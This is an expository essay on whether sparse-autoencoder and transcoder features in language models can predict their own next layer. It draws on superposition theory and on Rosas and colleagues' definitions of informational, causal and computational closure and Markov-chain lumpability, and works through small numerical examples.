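# Superposition Interference and Closure: Whether a Network's Features Can Predict Their Own Next State

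## Neurons, features and the question of closure

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by the computations inside it. A network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret directly, so researchers describe them in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean" or "this is a Polish surname", that is present with some strength. This description leaves out some of the detail in the numbers. A level of description has closure if its own variables are enough to predict its next state. For a neural network, the question is whether the features at one layer are enough to predict the features at the next, or whether the prediction needs some of the detail that the features omit.

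Much interpretability work assumes that a network's features are enough to predict their own next state. An explanation of the form "these two features together produce that one" is a small prediction made from features alone. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the larger hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Such a description can be written in terms of features only if nothing else is needed to predict their next state.

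### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, and puts out another. The vector that a network holds at one layer for one position in its input is an activation. Writing $x_\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$, the layer is a function $F_\ell$ with

$$x_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(x_\ell).$$

After training, the network's function is fixed, so the same input vector always gives the same output vector. Closure holds for the full activation because it is the next layer's only input.

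Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Each block reads from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream's coordinate system is arbitrary, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

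Two kinds of block take turns. For one token at one layer, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates in essentially this form:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The first is attention. An attention head $h$ reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to the residual stream of another. One part of its calculation determines which tokens to draw on, and a separate part determines what to copy from them. The next activation at a given position therefore depends on activations at earlier positions as well, so $x_\ell$ in the layer equation has to stand for all of them together. Features also have to be considered across positions, because a single token's features can't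 be expected to predict that token's next features if a head brings in information from three sentences earlier.

The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer design, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through the nonlinearity. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework* calculates that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and that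 they can affect the equally numerous neurons above only through that stream.

### From neurons to features

Neurons were the obvious units to interpret, and some are easy to interpret. Vision models, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two further reasons why the field moved away from neurons: representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve a great many neurons.

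The alternative was to look for directions in activation space that need not line up with any neuron. On this view, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, and the activation is the sum

$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The best-known evidence that networks represent features linearly comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linear representation requires only that the activation be a linear function of the feature strengths, which may themselves be complicated nonlinear functions of the input.

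An activation space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also looks like a faint trace of several others, an effect called interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) names two conditions that limit the harm from interference. Features must be sparse, so that only a few are active on any one input and most possible collisions never happen, and the network must be able to tolerate small errors from the collisions that remain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks that represented five sparse features in two dimensions.

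*Toy Models of Superposition* conjectures that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which every feature has its own neuron. If the conjecture were right and the noise negligible, closure would follow almost immediately. The features would be the neurons of the larger network, and each of its layers would compute the next set of features from the current one. Under this conjecture, closure therefore depends on how large the noise is and whether it stays small from layer to layer.

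The prevalence of polysemantic neurons is only indirect evidence for superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a case in which a polysemantic neuron achieves a lower loss than a monosemantic one, although there is no superposition. Suppose one neuron, which either fires or does not, has to help predict the next token, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each call for a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.8. If it fires for either of the first two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features are orthogonal to one another but not aligned with the neurons.

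The superposition hypothesis is now disputed for MLP neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons and that most neurons in current models have one main function. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replies that the number of neurons a model needs for each token rises steeply with model size in some model families. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. The residual stream, however, has no privileged coordinates, and the hundred-to-one compression applies to it regardless of what the neurons turn out to mean.

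Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* considers defining it as any function of the input, as a property that humans can understand, or as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper leans towards the third definition but acknowledges that it is slightly circular. A July 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread allows for features that take up several dimensions and treats linearity as the property that matters. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude that the field still lacks satisfying formal definitions, and that the superposition hypothesis may be true or merely useful.

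The essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates the claim that many of a network's features are directions, which it regards as well supported, from the claim that all or nearly all of them are, which it doubts. A large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the computation only if the second claim were true and each direction had a single human-readable meaning. Evidence for the first claim does not settle the question of closure, because the next layer may depend on features nobody has catalogued.

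### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

With no definition to appeal to, researchers in practice let a trained model say what the features are. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a learned list of directions, called a dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

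$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix with one row per feature, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these, and the directions $d_i$, to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as L1, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature and so discourages activating features that improve the reconstruction only slightly. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths, setting the others to zero. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders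 for Interpretability* (2025) uses this TopK rule because it fixes the number of active features directly.

Dictionaries are much wider than the activations they describe. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one with 4,096 features for an MLP of 512 neurons, and trained others with up to 131,072. Finding the strengths of that many features from 512 numbers would be impossible without sparsity, because there are far more unknowns than equations.

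An SAE describes a state of the network but not how the network gets from one state to the next. A feature after an MLP can depend on a feature before it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to get around this problem. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input.

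$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with training loss

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1 ,$$

where the last term is again the sum of the feature strengths. The result is a wider, sparser stand-in for the MLP. Its task is harder than an SAE's. As *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out, an SAE sees the very vector it has to reproduce and needs only a sparse code for it, whereas a transcoder never sees its target and must approximate the layer's nonlinear map.

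Transcoders are now standard. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses them on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations have 4,096 numbers, and the transcoders use 131,072 features, with 128 active at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features in each layer for the Qwen-3 models. A transcoder's encoder takes the full activation $x$ as input rather than a list of features from the previous layer, so even a good transcoder does not prove closure.

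### Two routes to the next layer

Some descriptions in physics are closed, meaning that they can predict what happens next without the details they leave out. When a sealed, rigid tank of gas is heated, its old pressure and temperature, together with its new temperature, determine its new pressure. The calculation doesn't require the positions and speeds of the roughly $10^{23}$ molecules.

The average wind speed is not enough to predict its own future value. Friction with the ground slows the air by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the wind speed. A steady wind of 10 metres per second and a gusty one that spends half its time at 5 and half at 15 have the same average speed, but the average of the squares is 100 for the steady wind and 125 for the gusty one. The gusty wind therefore slows faster, so the two averages will differ later, and no formula that uses only the current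 average can predict both.

The same test applies to a network. Let $E_\ell$ be the procedure that reads feature strengths off the activation at layer $\ell$, for instance the encoder of an SAE. There are two routes from the activation at one layer to the features at the next. The first runs the layer and then reads off the features. The second reads off the features straight away and then applies some rule $G_\ell$ that takes in features and nothing else. The description is closed if a rule exists for which the routes agree:

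$$E_{\ell+1}\big(F_\ell(x_\ell)\big) = G_\ell\big(E_\ell(x_\ell)\big).$$

Interpretability papers seldom use the word closure, and the comparison with gases and winds is an analogy. The equation itself needs no physics.

A small example shows what closure requires. Let the activation be two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and let the readout keep $a$ and discard $b$. If the layer turns $a$ into $2a$ and $b$ into $ab$, the description is closed, because the next value of $a$ does not depend on the discarded $b$. If the layer instead turns $a$ into $a + b$, closure fails. The activations $(3, 0)$ and $(3, 5)$ have the same feature, but the next layer's features are 3 and 8, so no choice of $G$ can predict both. In an intermediate case, $b$ would equal $a$ on every input the network received. The rule "double it" would then work perfectly on those inputs but fail if someone intervened to change $a$ alone.

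Sparsity causes the feature list to lose detail, even though the dictionary has 131,072 entries and the activation has only 4,096 dimensions. With 128 features active, the feature strengths depend, for small enough changes, on only 128 weighted sums of the activation. The activation can therefore shift slightly in at least 3,968 independent directions without altering any feature strength. Only measurement can show whether the network actually moves in those directions, and whether the next layer responds when it does.

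Dunefsky and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a Polish-surname feature before an MLP helps to activate some feature after it. The experiment cannot show whether an English surname would have done the same, or whether the Polish-surname feature could fire on another input without activating the later one. This is because the first feature affects the second through neurons whose response depends on everything else in the activation. A rule that used only features would answer both questions, if such a rule exists.

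## Informational, causal and computational closure

The two-route test suits a system whose present state determines its next one, and a rule that uses only the present coarse description. But many systems are random, and some coarse descriptions are predictable only from their history. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) define three kinds of closure that cover these cases and prove how they are related. They look for levels of description in natural systems that are independent of lower-level detail in the way software is. When a computer runs c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, and the electrons in the transistors could have moved in many other ways without changing it.

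The theory concerns a process with a detailed state $X_t$ at time $t$ and a coarse-grained state $Z_t = f(X_t)$, where $f$ merges some detailed states. It assumes that $X_t$ is discrete and that the statistics of the process do not change over time. In a neural network, the layer number would take the place of time, and the second assumption would usually fail because each layer applies a different function.

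### Causal states and the three criteria

A history usually contains far more detail than you need to predict what comes next. Two histories are interchangeable for prediction if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A causal state is a complete set of interchangeable histories. A fair coin has one causal state, because past tosses don't change the odds. The repeating sequence AABBAABB... has four, because the last two letters determine the rest and each of the four possible pairs has a different continuation.

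A process's ε-machine consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) restates that the causal states are the minimal grouping of histories that predicts as well as possible.

A coarse process $Z$ has an ε-machine, built from its own history. Rosas and colleagues add a υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying"), which groups the histories of the detailed process $X$ by their forecasts for $Z$. Writing $x_{\le t}$ for a history up to time $t$ and $z_{t+1:t+L}$ for the next $L$ values of $Z$, two detailed histories belong to the same state of the υ-machine if

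$$p(z_{t+1:t+L} \mid x_{\le t}) = p(z_{t+1:t+L} \mid x'_{\le t}) \quad \text{for every } L.$$

The υ-machine therefore keeps exactly those details of $X$ that help predict the future of $Z$. The ε-machine of $Z$ is the best substitute for someone who can observe only $Z$.

Informational closure compares how well the two histories predict. It uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about $B$ from learning $A$, measured in bits. The coarse process is informationally closed if

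$$I(Z_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L}) = I(X_{\le t};\, Z_{t+1:t+L}) \quad \text{for every } L.$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, because anyone with the detailed history can compute the coarse one. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) writes the gap between the two sides as an average divergence between two forecasts, so the sides are equal only if the forecasts coincide for every history that occurs with positive probability. According to *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014), Bertschinger and colleagues introduced this idea of closure in 2006 to describe systems that can be understood without reference to their environment.

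Causal closure holds if the states of $Z$'s ε-machine match the states of its υ-machine one to one, so that every detail of $X$ that matters to $Z$'s future is already visible in $Z$'s past. Philosophers of physics use the same phrase for a different claim, that lower-level physical causes are complete. Ellis (2020) disputes that claim in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*.

Computational closure compares the ε-machine of $Z$ with the ε-machine of $X$. Write $S^X_t$ and $S^Z_t$ for their causal states. The coarse process is computationally closed if some map $f^*$ turns one into the other, $S^Z_t = f^*(S^X_t)$, so that both paths through this diagram lead to the same place:

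$$\begin{array}{ccc} X & \xrightarrow{\ \text{causal states}\ } & S^X \\ {\scriptstyle f}\,\big\downarrow & & \big\downarrow\,{\scriptstyle f^*} \\ Z & \xrightarrow{\ \text{causal states}\ } & S^Z \end{array}$$

One can coarse-grain the data and then model it, or model the detailed data and then coarse-grain the model. The term "computational closure" comes from treating an ε-machine as an automaton, whose current state and next input symbol determine its next state. Merging symbols normally destroys this property, because a merged symbol may lead from one state to several. Under computational closure, merging the states in a suitable way restores it.

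### A three-state chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Rosas and colleagues illustrate causal closure with a general three-state chain. Here is one with invented numbers:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

If we merge a and b into a single state, 0, and rename c as 1, the chain moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.3 whether it was in a or b. The chain is more likely to move from a to b than from b to a, but this doesn't affect when the next 1 arrives. The υ-machine and the ε-machine of the merged process both have two states, and the level is closed. The general condition for this merger is $p(c \mid a) = p(c \mid b)$.

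If the second row is changed to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, b moves to c with probability 0.5. Someone who can see the detailed state will forecast a 1 with probability 0.3 from a and 0.5 from b. Someone who sees only that the merged state is 0 has to average the two. Over a long run, three quarters of the visits to 0 are visits to a, so the average forecast is 0.35.

The merged history improves the forecast a little. State c never leads directly to b, so the first 0 after a 1 must be an a, and the correct forecast for the chance of a 1 next is 0.3. After two 0s in a row the best forecast is about 0.357, after three it is 0.38, and as the run grows longer it approaches 0.4. It never reaches 0.5, so an observer of the merged process can't identify the moments when the chance of a 1 is actually 0.5, however long they watch.

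Knowing the detailed state instead of the merged one reduces uncertainty about the next merged state by only about 0.015 bits on average, or about 0.012 bits when the entire merged history is known. These averages are small partly because the chain spends only 3/19 of its time in b. Still, any reduction above zero rules out informational closure.

The merger also makes the process harder to model, even though it removes detail. The detailed chain has three causal states, but the merged process has infinitely many, because its forecast changes with the length of the current run of 0s. Computational closure fails too, since no map can turn three states into infinitely many. Rosas and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a process with two causal states has infinitely many after a merger.

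### How the criteria are related

The first theorem of Rosas and colleagues is that informational and causal closure are equivalent. This holds for any coarse-graining, including one that uses the history of $X$ as well as its present state. The equivalence is not obvious, because informational closure compares two quantities while causal closure compares two structures. The proof depends on both machines being minimal. If $Z$'s history predicts $Z$ as well as $X$'s history does, then so do $Z$'s causal states. The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping that predicts this well, so its states must be mergers of $Z$'s causal states. But $Z$'s causal states are already as coarse as accurate prediction allows, so none can be merged and the two sets of states match.

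Their second theorem is that either of these properties implies computational closure if $Z_t$ depends only on the present state $X_t$. Two histories with the same forecast for $X$ then have the same forecast for $f(X)$. The υ-machine is therefore a coarse-graining of $X$'s ε-machine, and under causal closure it is also the ε-machine of $Z$.

The restriction to the present state is necessary. Suppose that $X$ is a series of fair coin tosses and $Z$ consists of the latest two. The history of $Z$ contains every toss, so $Z$ is informationally closed. The next value of $Z$ will include the latest toss again, so its forecast depends on whether that toss was heads or tails. $Z$ therefore has two causal states, while $X$ has only one, and no function can map one state to two. Rosas and colleagues offer a delayed copy, $Z_t = X_{t-1}$, as their counterexample, but this $Z$ is not informationally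 closed if $X$ has any randomness. The history of $X$ includes $X_t$, which determines the next value of $Z$ but is not in $Z$'s own history.

Computational closure does not imply informational or causal closure. The standard example, which Rosas and colleagues adapt from Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), is a chain with four states. From states 1 and 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Merging 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B, produces a sequence of letters. If all four states are equally likely at the start, this sequence is indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine has a single state, and any machine can be coarse-grained to a single state, so the merged process is computationally closed. But the detailed state determines the next letter, which is always A after 1 or 3 and B after 2 or 4. At every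 step, it therefore provides one bit of information about the next letter that the merged history does not.

The converse fails because computational closure requires only that $Z$'s causal states can be determined from $X$'s, not that $Z$ preserves every difference in $X$ that affects $Z$'s future. If $Z$ looks purely random at its own level, it is automatically computationally closed, even when $X$ determines it completely.

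Studying the letters alone would not reveal this problem. Once the present letter is known, earlier letters don't help predict the next one, so the level could easily be mistaken for self-contained. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) proves that informational closure over one step implies this property, and notes that closure is stronger. A convincing test of closure therefore has to include the detailed state among the candidate predictors.

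### Lumpability

Mathematicians studied a version of this problem long before anyone linked it to emergence. According to *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018), Kemeny and Snell did the initial work on when merging the states of a Markov chain produces another Markov chain. A chain is strongly lumpable for a given merger if the merged process is Markov, with the same transition probabilities, for every starting distribution. It is weakly lumpable if the merged process is Markov for at least one starting distribution.

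The transition table shows whether a chain is strongly lumpable: all the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each group. The first version of the three-state chain passes this test, but the altered version does not. The four-state chain is only weakly lumpable. States 1 and 2 both appear as A, but the next letter is certainly A if the chain starts in state 1 and certainly B if it starts in state 2. The coin-toss behaviour depended on starting with an even mixture.

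For a stationary chain that can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, both properties can be written using conditional entropy, $H(A \mid B)$, the uncertainty that remains about $A$ once $B$ is known:

$$\text{strong: } H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) = H(Z_{t+1} \mid X_t), \qquad \text{weak: } H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) = H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_{\le t}).$$

Under strong lumpability, knowing the detailed state would not improve a forecast of the merged process's next state. Weak lumpability only rules out improvement from knowing more of that process's own past.

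The third theorem connects closure to lumpability. The process $X$ need not be a Markov chain, but its causal states always form one, so Rosas and colleagues apply the definitions of lumpability to the causal states. Computationally closed levels correspond to weakly lumpable groupings of these states. If the chain of causal states can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, then informationally closed coarse-grainings of the present state correspond to strongly lumpable groupings. Informational closure is therefore more robust, because it depends mostly on the transition probabilities, whereas computational closure can fail if the distribution of states departs slightly from the long-run distribution.

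The difference between grouping causal states and grouping the original states matters when a level has memory. Take a deterministic cycle from a to b to c to d and back to a, with a and b merged into A and c and d merged into B. The output is AABBAABB... An A is followed by another A half of the time, so the present letter doesn't predict the next one and the merger is not lumpable. But the last two letters predict the rest perfectly, so the level is informationally closed if predictions can use its past letters. It would fail the two-route test, whose rule can use only the present coarse state. Pfante and colleagues' definition of informational closure is likewise a one-step condition, $I(Z_{t+1}; X_t \mid Z_t) = 0$, which means that once the present coarse state is known, the detailed state adds no information about the next coarse state.

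Knowing the history of merged states does not always make up for the detail lost by merging. In another of Rosas and colleagues' examples, knowing the last two merged states leaves 0.733 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and a longer merged history would not reduce it. Knowing the present detailed state leaves 0.552 bits.

### Trivial closure and useful closure

Some levels are closed for uninteresting reasons. If $f$ sends every state to the same constant, there is nothing to predict and both mutual informations are zero. A level can also be closed because it is pure noise. If the detailed state consists of a signal and a stream of independent random numbers, and $Z$ keeps only the random numbers, the signal can't improve the forecast because each new number is independent of everything before it. Counting closed levels can also count the same process twice, since if the detailed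 state contains two copies of a process, each copy is a closed level.

Rosas and colleagues deal with these cases by comparing ε-machines. Noise and a constant each have a one-state machine, so they count as computationally equivalent and trivial. The two copies have identical machines, so they count as one computation. A closed level is informative if its machine has more than one state, and it simplifies the system if its machine differs from that of the detailed process. The first version of the three-state chain meets both conditions. Changing the last row so that c also moves to itself with probability 0.3 would keep the merged level closed but turn it into noise.

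A conserved quantity may or may not store information about the starting state. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update by the same local rule. Under rule 150, on a row whose ends join up, each cell becomes 1 if the sum of itself and its two neighbours is odd, and 0 if it is even. The parity of the whole row then never changes, so it stores one bit about the starting state. Rule 60 does the same with only one neighbour. Every cell is then counted twice in the total, so the parity is always even after an update and stores no information about the starting state.

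The Ehrenfest model of a gas provides a more useful closed level. At each step, one of $n$ molecules in a two-chamber container is picked at random and switches chambers with probability $q$. If the first chamber holds $z$ molecules, the count falls by one with probability $qz/n$, rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$, and otherwise stays the same. The count is a closed level because these probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in each chamber. Closed levels can also be nested. In a random walk over a network of communities with uniform connections inside and between them, the identity of the current community is a closed level, and so is its size.

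A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, is closer to the problem of features. Its neurons take the values +1 and −1, and its connection weights are sums of products of stored patterns. For pattern $p^\mu$, the overlap with the current state is

$$Z^\mu_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p^\mu_i X^i_t .$$

Substituting the weights into the update rule shows that the input to neuron $j$ is $\sum_\mu p^\mu_j Z^\mu_t$. The overlaps therefore determine the probability of every next state, and so of the next overlaps. Each overlap is a projection onto a direction, much like a feature strength, so this network has a short list of projections that is closed. The list is closed because the weights contain nothing except the stored patterns. A dictionary learned from a language model's activations is not guaranteed to be closed.

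Rosas has since proposed that symmetry explains why many closed levels exist. If the detailed states of a Markov process can be rearranged without changing its transition probabilities, then grouping the states that can be rearranged into one another gives an informationally closed level. In the Ehrenfest model, relabelling the molecules leaves the dynamics unchanged, and the resulting level is the molecule count. Smaller sets of symmetries give finer closed levels. Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. In the closed three-state chain, swapping a and b would change the transition probabilities, but merging them still gives a closed level.

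Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored rotated and reflected versions of the letters G, J and R. Groupings based on the symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings of the same size. Tracking only a grouped quantity can also take far less computation. With noisy measurements of 40 Ehrenfest molecules, updating the probabilities of every arrangement once would take about 14 days at $10^{18}$ operations per second, while updating those of the molecule count alone would take a few femtoseconds. Estimating the count takes less computation partly because it ignores some of the evidence in the individual measurements.

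There is a separate dispute about whether closure counts as emergence. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its parts lack, and lists closure among the other characteristics that people associate with emergence. McKenzie argues that nobody has established whether these characteristics are necessary or sufficient for novelty in this sense. The objection does not affect the theorems, and a description can be useful for prediction whether or not it is novel.

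### Prediction and intervention

The definition of causal closure does not by itself establish what would happen under an intervention. Both machines are built from probabilities of what follows what, and the first theorem shows that causal closure is equivalent to a statement about prediction. Rosas and colleagues therefore note that causal states support claims about interventions only if the system is fully observed, or equivalently, if the measured probabilities would still hold when someone intervened. Otherwise the states are causes only in the sense of Granger causality, meaning that they are the best available predictors.

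Causal states can capture a variable that predicts an outcome without causing it. Suppose the detailed record contains barometer readings and rainfall but not air pressure. The record's causal states will reflect the fact that a falling needle predicts rain, even though pushing the needle down by hand will not make it rain. Hidden variables are less of an obstacle in a neural network because researchers can record every activation, but an intervention can still create activations that no ordinary input produces.

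### Nearly closed levels

Exact lumpability is the exception among Markov chains, and Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating ε-machines from data on large systems is difficult. Most practical questions are therefore about how far a level falls short of closure. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) measures this with matrices. For a chain that moves in discrete steps, let $P$ hold the detailed transition probabilities, let $C$ record which group each state belongs to, and let $q$ hold the transition probabilities between groups. Strong lumpability requires

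$$PC = Cq,$$

and the size of $PC - Cq$ measures the failure. In the altered three-state chain, a and b move to c with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. The single value that minimises the squared error is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.1 in each case.

Two newer frameworks turn the two-route test into a graded measure for general systems. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) treats a smaller distance between the results of the two routes as greater autonomy. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) defines a "closure defect" as the largest such distance over the states under consideration, and calls a level approximately closed if the defect stays within a chosen tolerance. It also allows a search for the best rule within a permitted class, so a large defect may result from too narrow a class as well as from missing information. According to the same paper, a small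 defect shows only that the coarse model is accurate, since a description that assigns every state the same value has no defect.

Worst-case and average measures can differ sharply. Suppose the altered three-state chain moves from state a to state b with probability 0.002 instead of 0.2, and stays in state a the rest of the time it would have moved to b. State b becomes very rare, and the average information lost by looking only at the present merged state falls from 0.015 bits to about 0.0003. The largest error of the 0.4 rule is still 0.1, because the forecasts for a and b differ as much as before. An average over ordinary behaviour could easily miss a failure of closure that occurs only in unusual states.

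The choice of measure also affects the search for good coarse-grainings. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) reviews methods that use the entropy conditions for lumpability to look for the way of merging states that brings the output closest to a Markov chain. These methods can settle on a level that is pure noise, because noise satisfies those conditions perfectly. To avoid this, researchers have proposed annealing, which changes the search criterion gradually.

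A small error in one step could in principle grow over many. For Markov chains, *Bounding the coarse graining error in hidden Markov dynamics* (2011) uses the deviation in a single step to derive error bounds that hold at all times. Bounds of this kind can be very loose. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) calculates in advance a guaranteed limit on the one-step discrepancy for partitions that nearly satisfy a related condition, exact lumpability. It reports that this limit always seemed much larger than the discrepancy itself.

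## What closure means for the features of a network

A trained layer is deterministic, so most of the tools for random processes are unnecessary, and closure for a single layer reduces to the two-route test. A dictionary makes that test more specific because its decoder separates what the features capture from what they miss.

Let $x$ be the activation that enters a layer $F$, let $E$ and $D$ be the encoder and decoder of the dictionary at that point, and let $E'$ be the encoder of the next layer's dictionary. If the layer includes attention, $x$ stands for the activations at all the relevant positions. Writing $z = E(x)$ for the feature strengths and $z'$ for the next layer's,

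$$x = D(z) + r, \qquad z' = E'(F(x)) = E'\big(F(D(z) + r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error. The features are closed over a set of activations if some rule $G$ gives $z' = G(z)$ for every activation in the set. In other words, any two activations in the set with the same feature strengths must lead to the same next features. Two such activations share the same $D(z)$ and can differ only in $r$, so every failure of closure comes from $r$.

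### How the next features depend on the error

For a small error, the dependence is roughly linear:

$$z' \approx E'\big(F(D(z))\big) + J\,r .$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes for how much each next feature changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. The error term vanishes only under special conditions. A perfect dictionary would make $r$ zero. The layer and the next encoder might be insensitive to $r$, for instance because its effects stay below the thresholds at which the next features fire. Or $r$ might be predictable from $z$, so a suitable rule can correct for it.

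Errors may be predictable, because the L1 penalty in SAE training pushes feature strengths down. Suppose a dictionary reports a feature as 1 too weak whenever it is active, so that an activation of 5 gets a strength of 4 and leaves $r = 1$. If the layer doubles the activation, the next value is 10. Decoding the 4 and running the layer on it gives 8, but the rule "double the strength and add 2" gives 10, and it is always right even though it uses only the feature strength. Closure is therefore possible even when $r$ is nonzero. The example also shows that the most obvious rule, $G_0(z) = E'(F(D(z)))$, which decodes the features, runs the layer and encodes the result, may not be the best. The rule with the smallest squared error predicts the average of $z'$ over all activations that share the strengths $z$.

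The error can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the share of variance left unexplained by one set of SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22.

### More features than dimensions

A dictionary puts out more numbers than it takes in, unlike a merger of states in a gas or a Markov chain. If its encoder lost no information, closure would be trivial, because one could recover $x$ from the features, run the layer and compute the next features exactly. This would work for any network, including one with random weights. Closure is a substantive claim only if the features lose information or the rule has to be simple.

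A standard SAE encoder is a ReLU layer. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) proves when such a layer preserves all the information in its input. If the possible inputs fill an open or strictly convex region, the layer gives different inputs different outputs if and only if the weight vectors of the active units span the whole input space at every input. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) had introduced an equivalent condition, the "directed spanning set". Preserving the input therefore depends on how many features are active at once, and 128 are far too few to span 4,096 dimensions.

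Thresholds alone can lose information. For example, a dictionary for a two-dimensional activation might have four features that point right, left, up and down, each firing by the amount that the activation extends in its direction. These four strengths determine the activation exactly. But if the readout subtracts 1 from each strength and sets negative results to zero, the activations $(3, 0.5)$ and $(3, -0.5)$ both give the strengths $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, because neither extends more than 1 up or down. If the layer then multiplies the vertical coordinate by ten, the same readout gives $(2, 0, 4, 0)$ for the first activation and $(2, 0, 0, 4)$ for the second, so no rule can predict the new strengths from the old ones in both cases.

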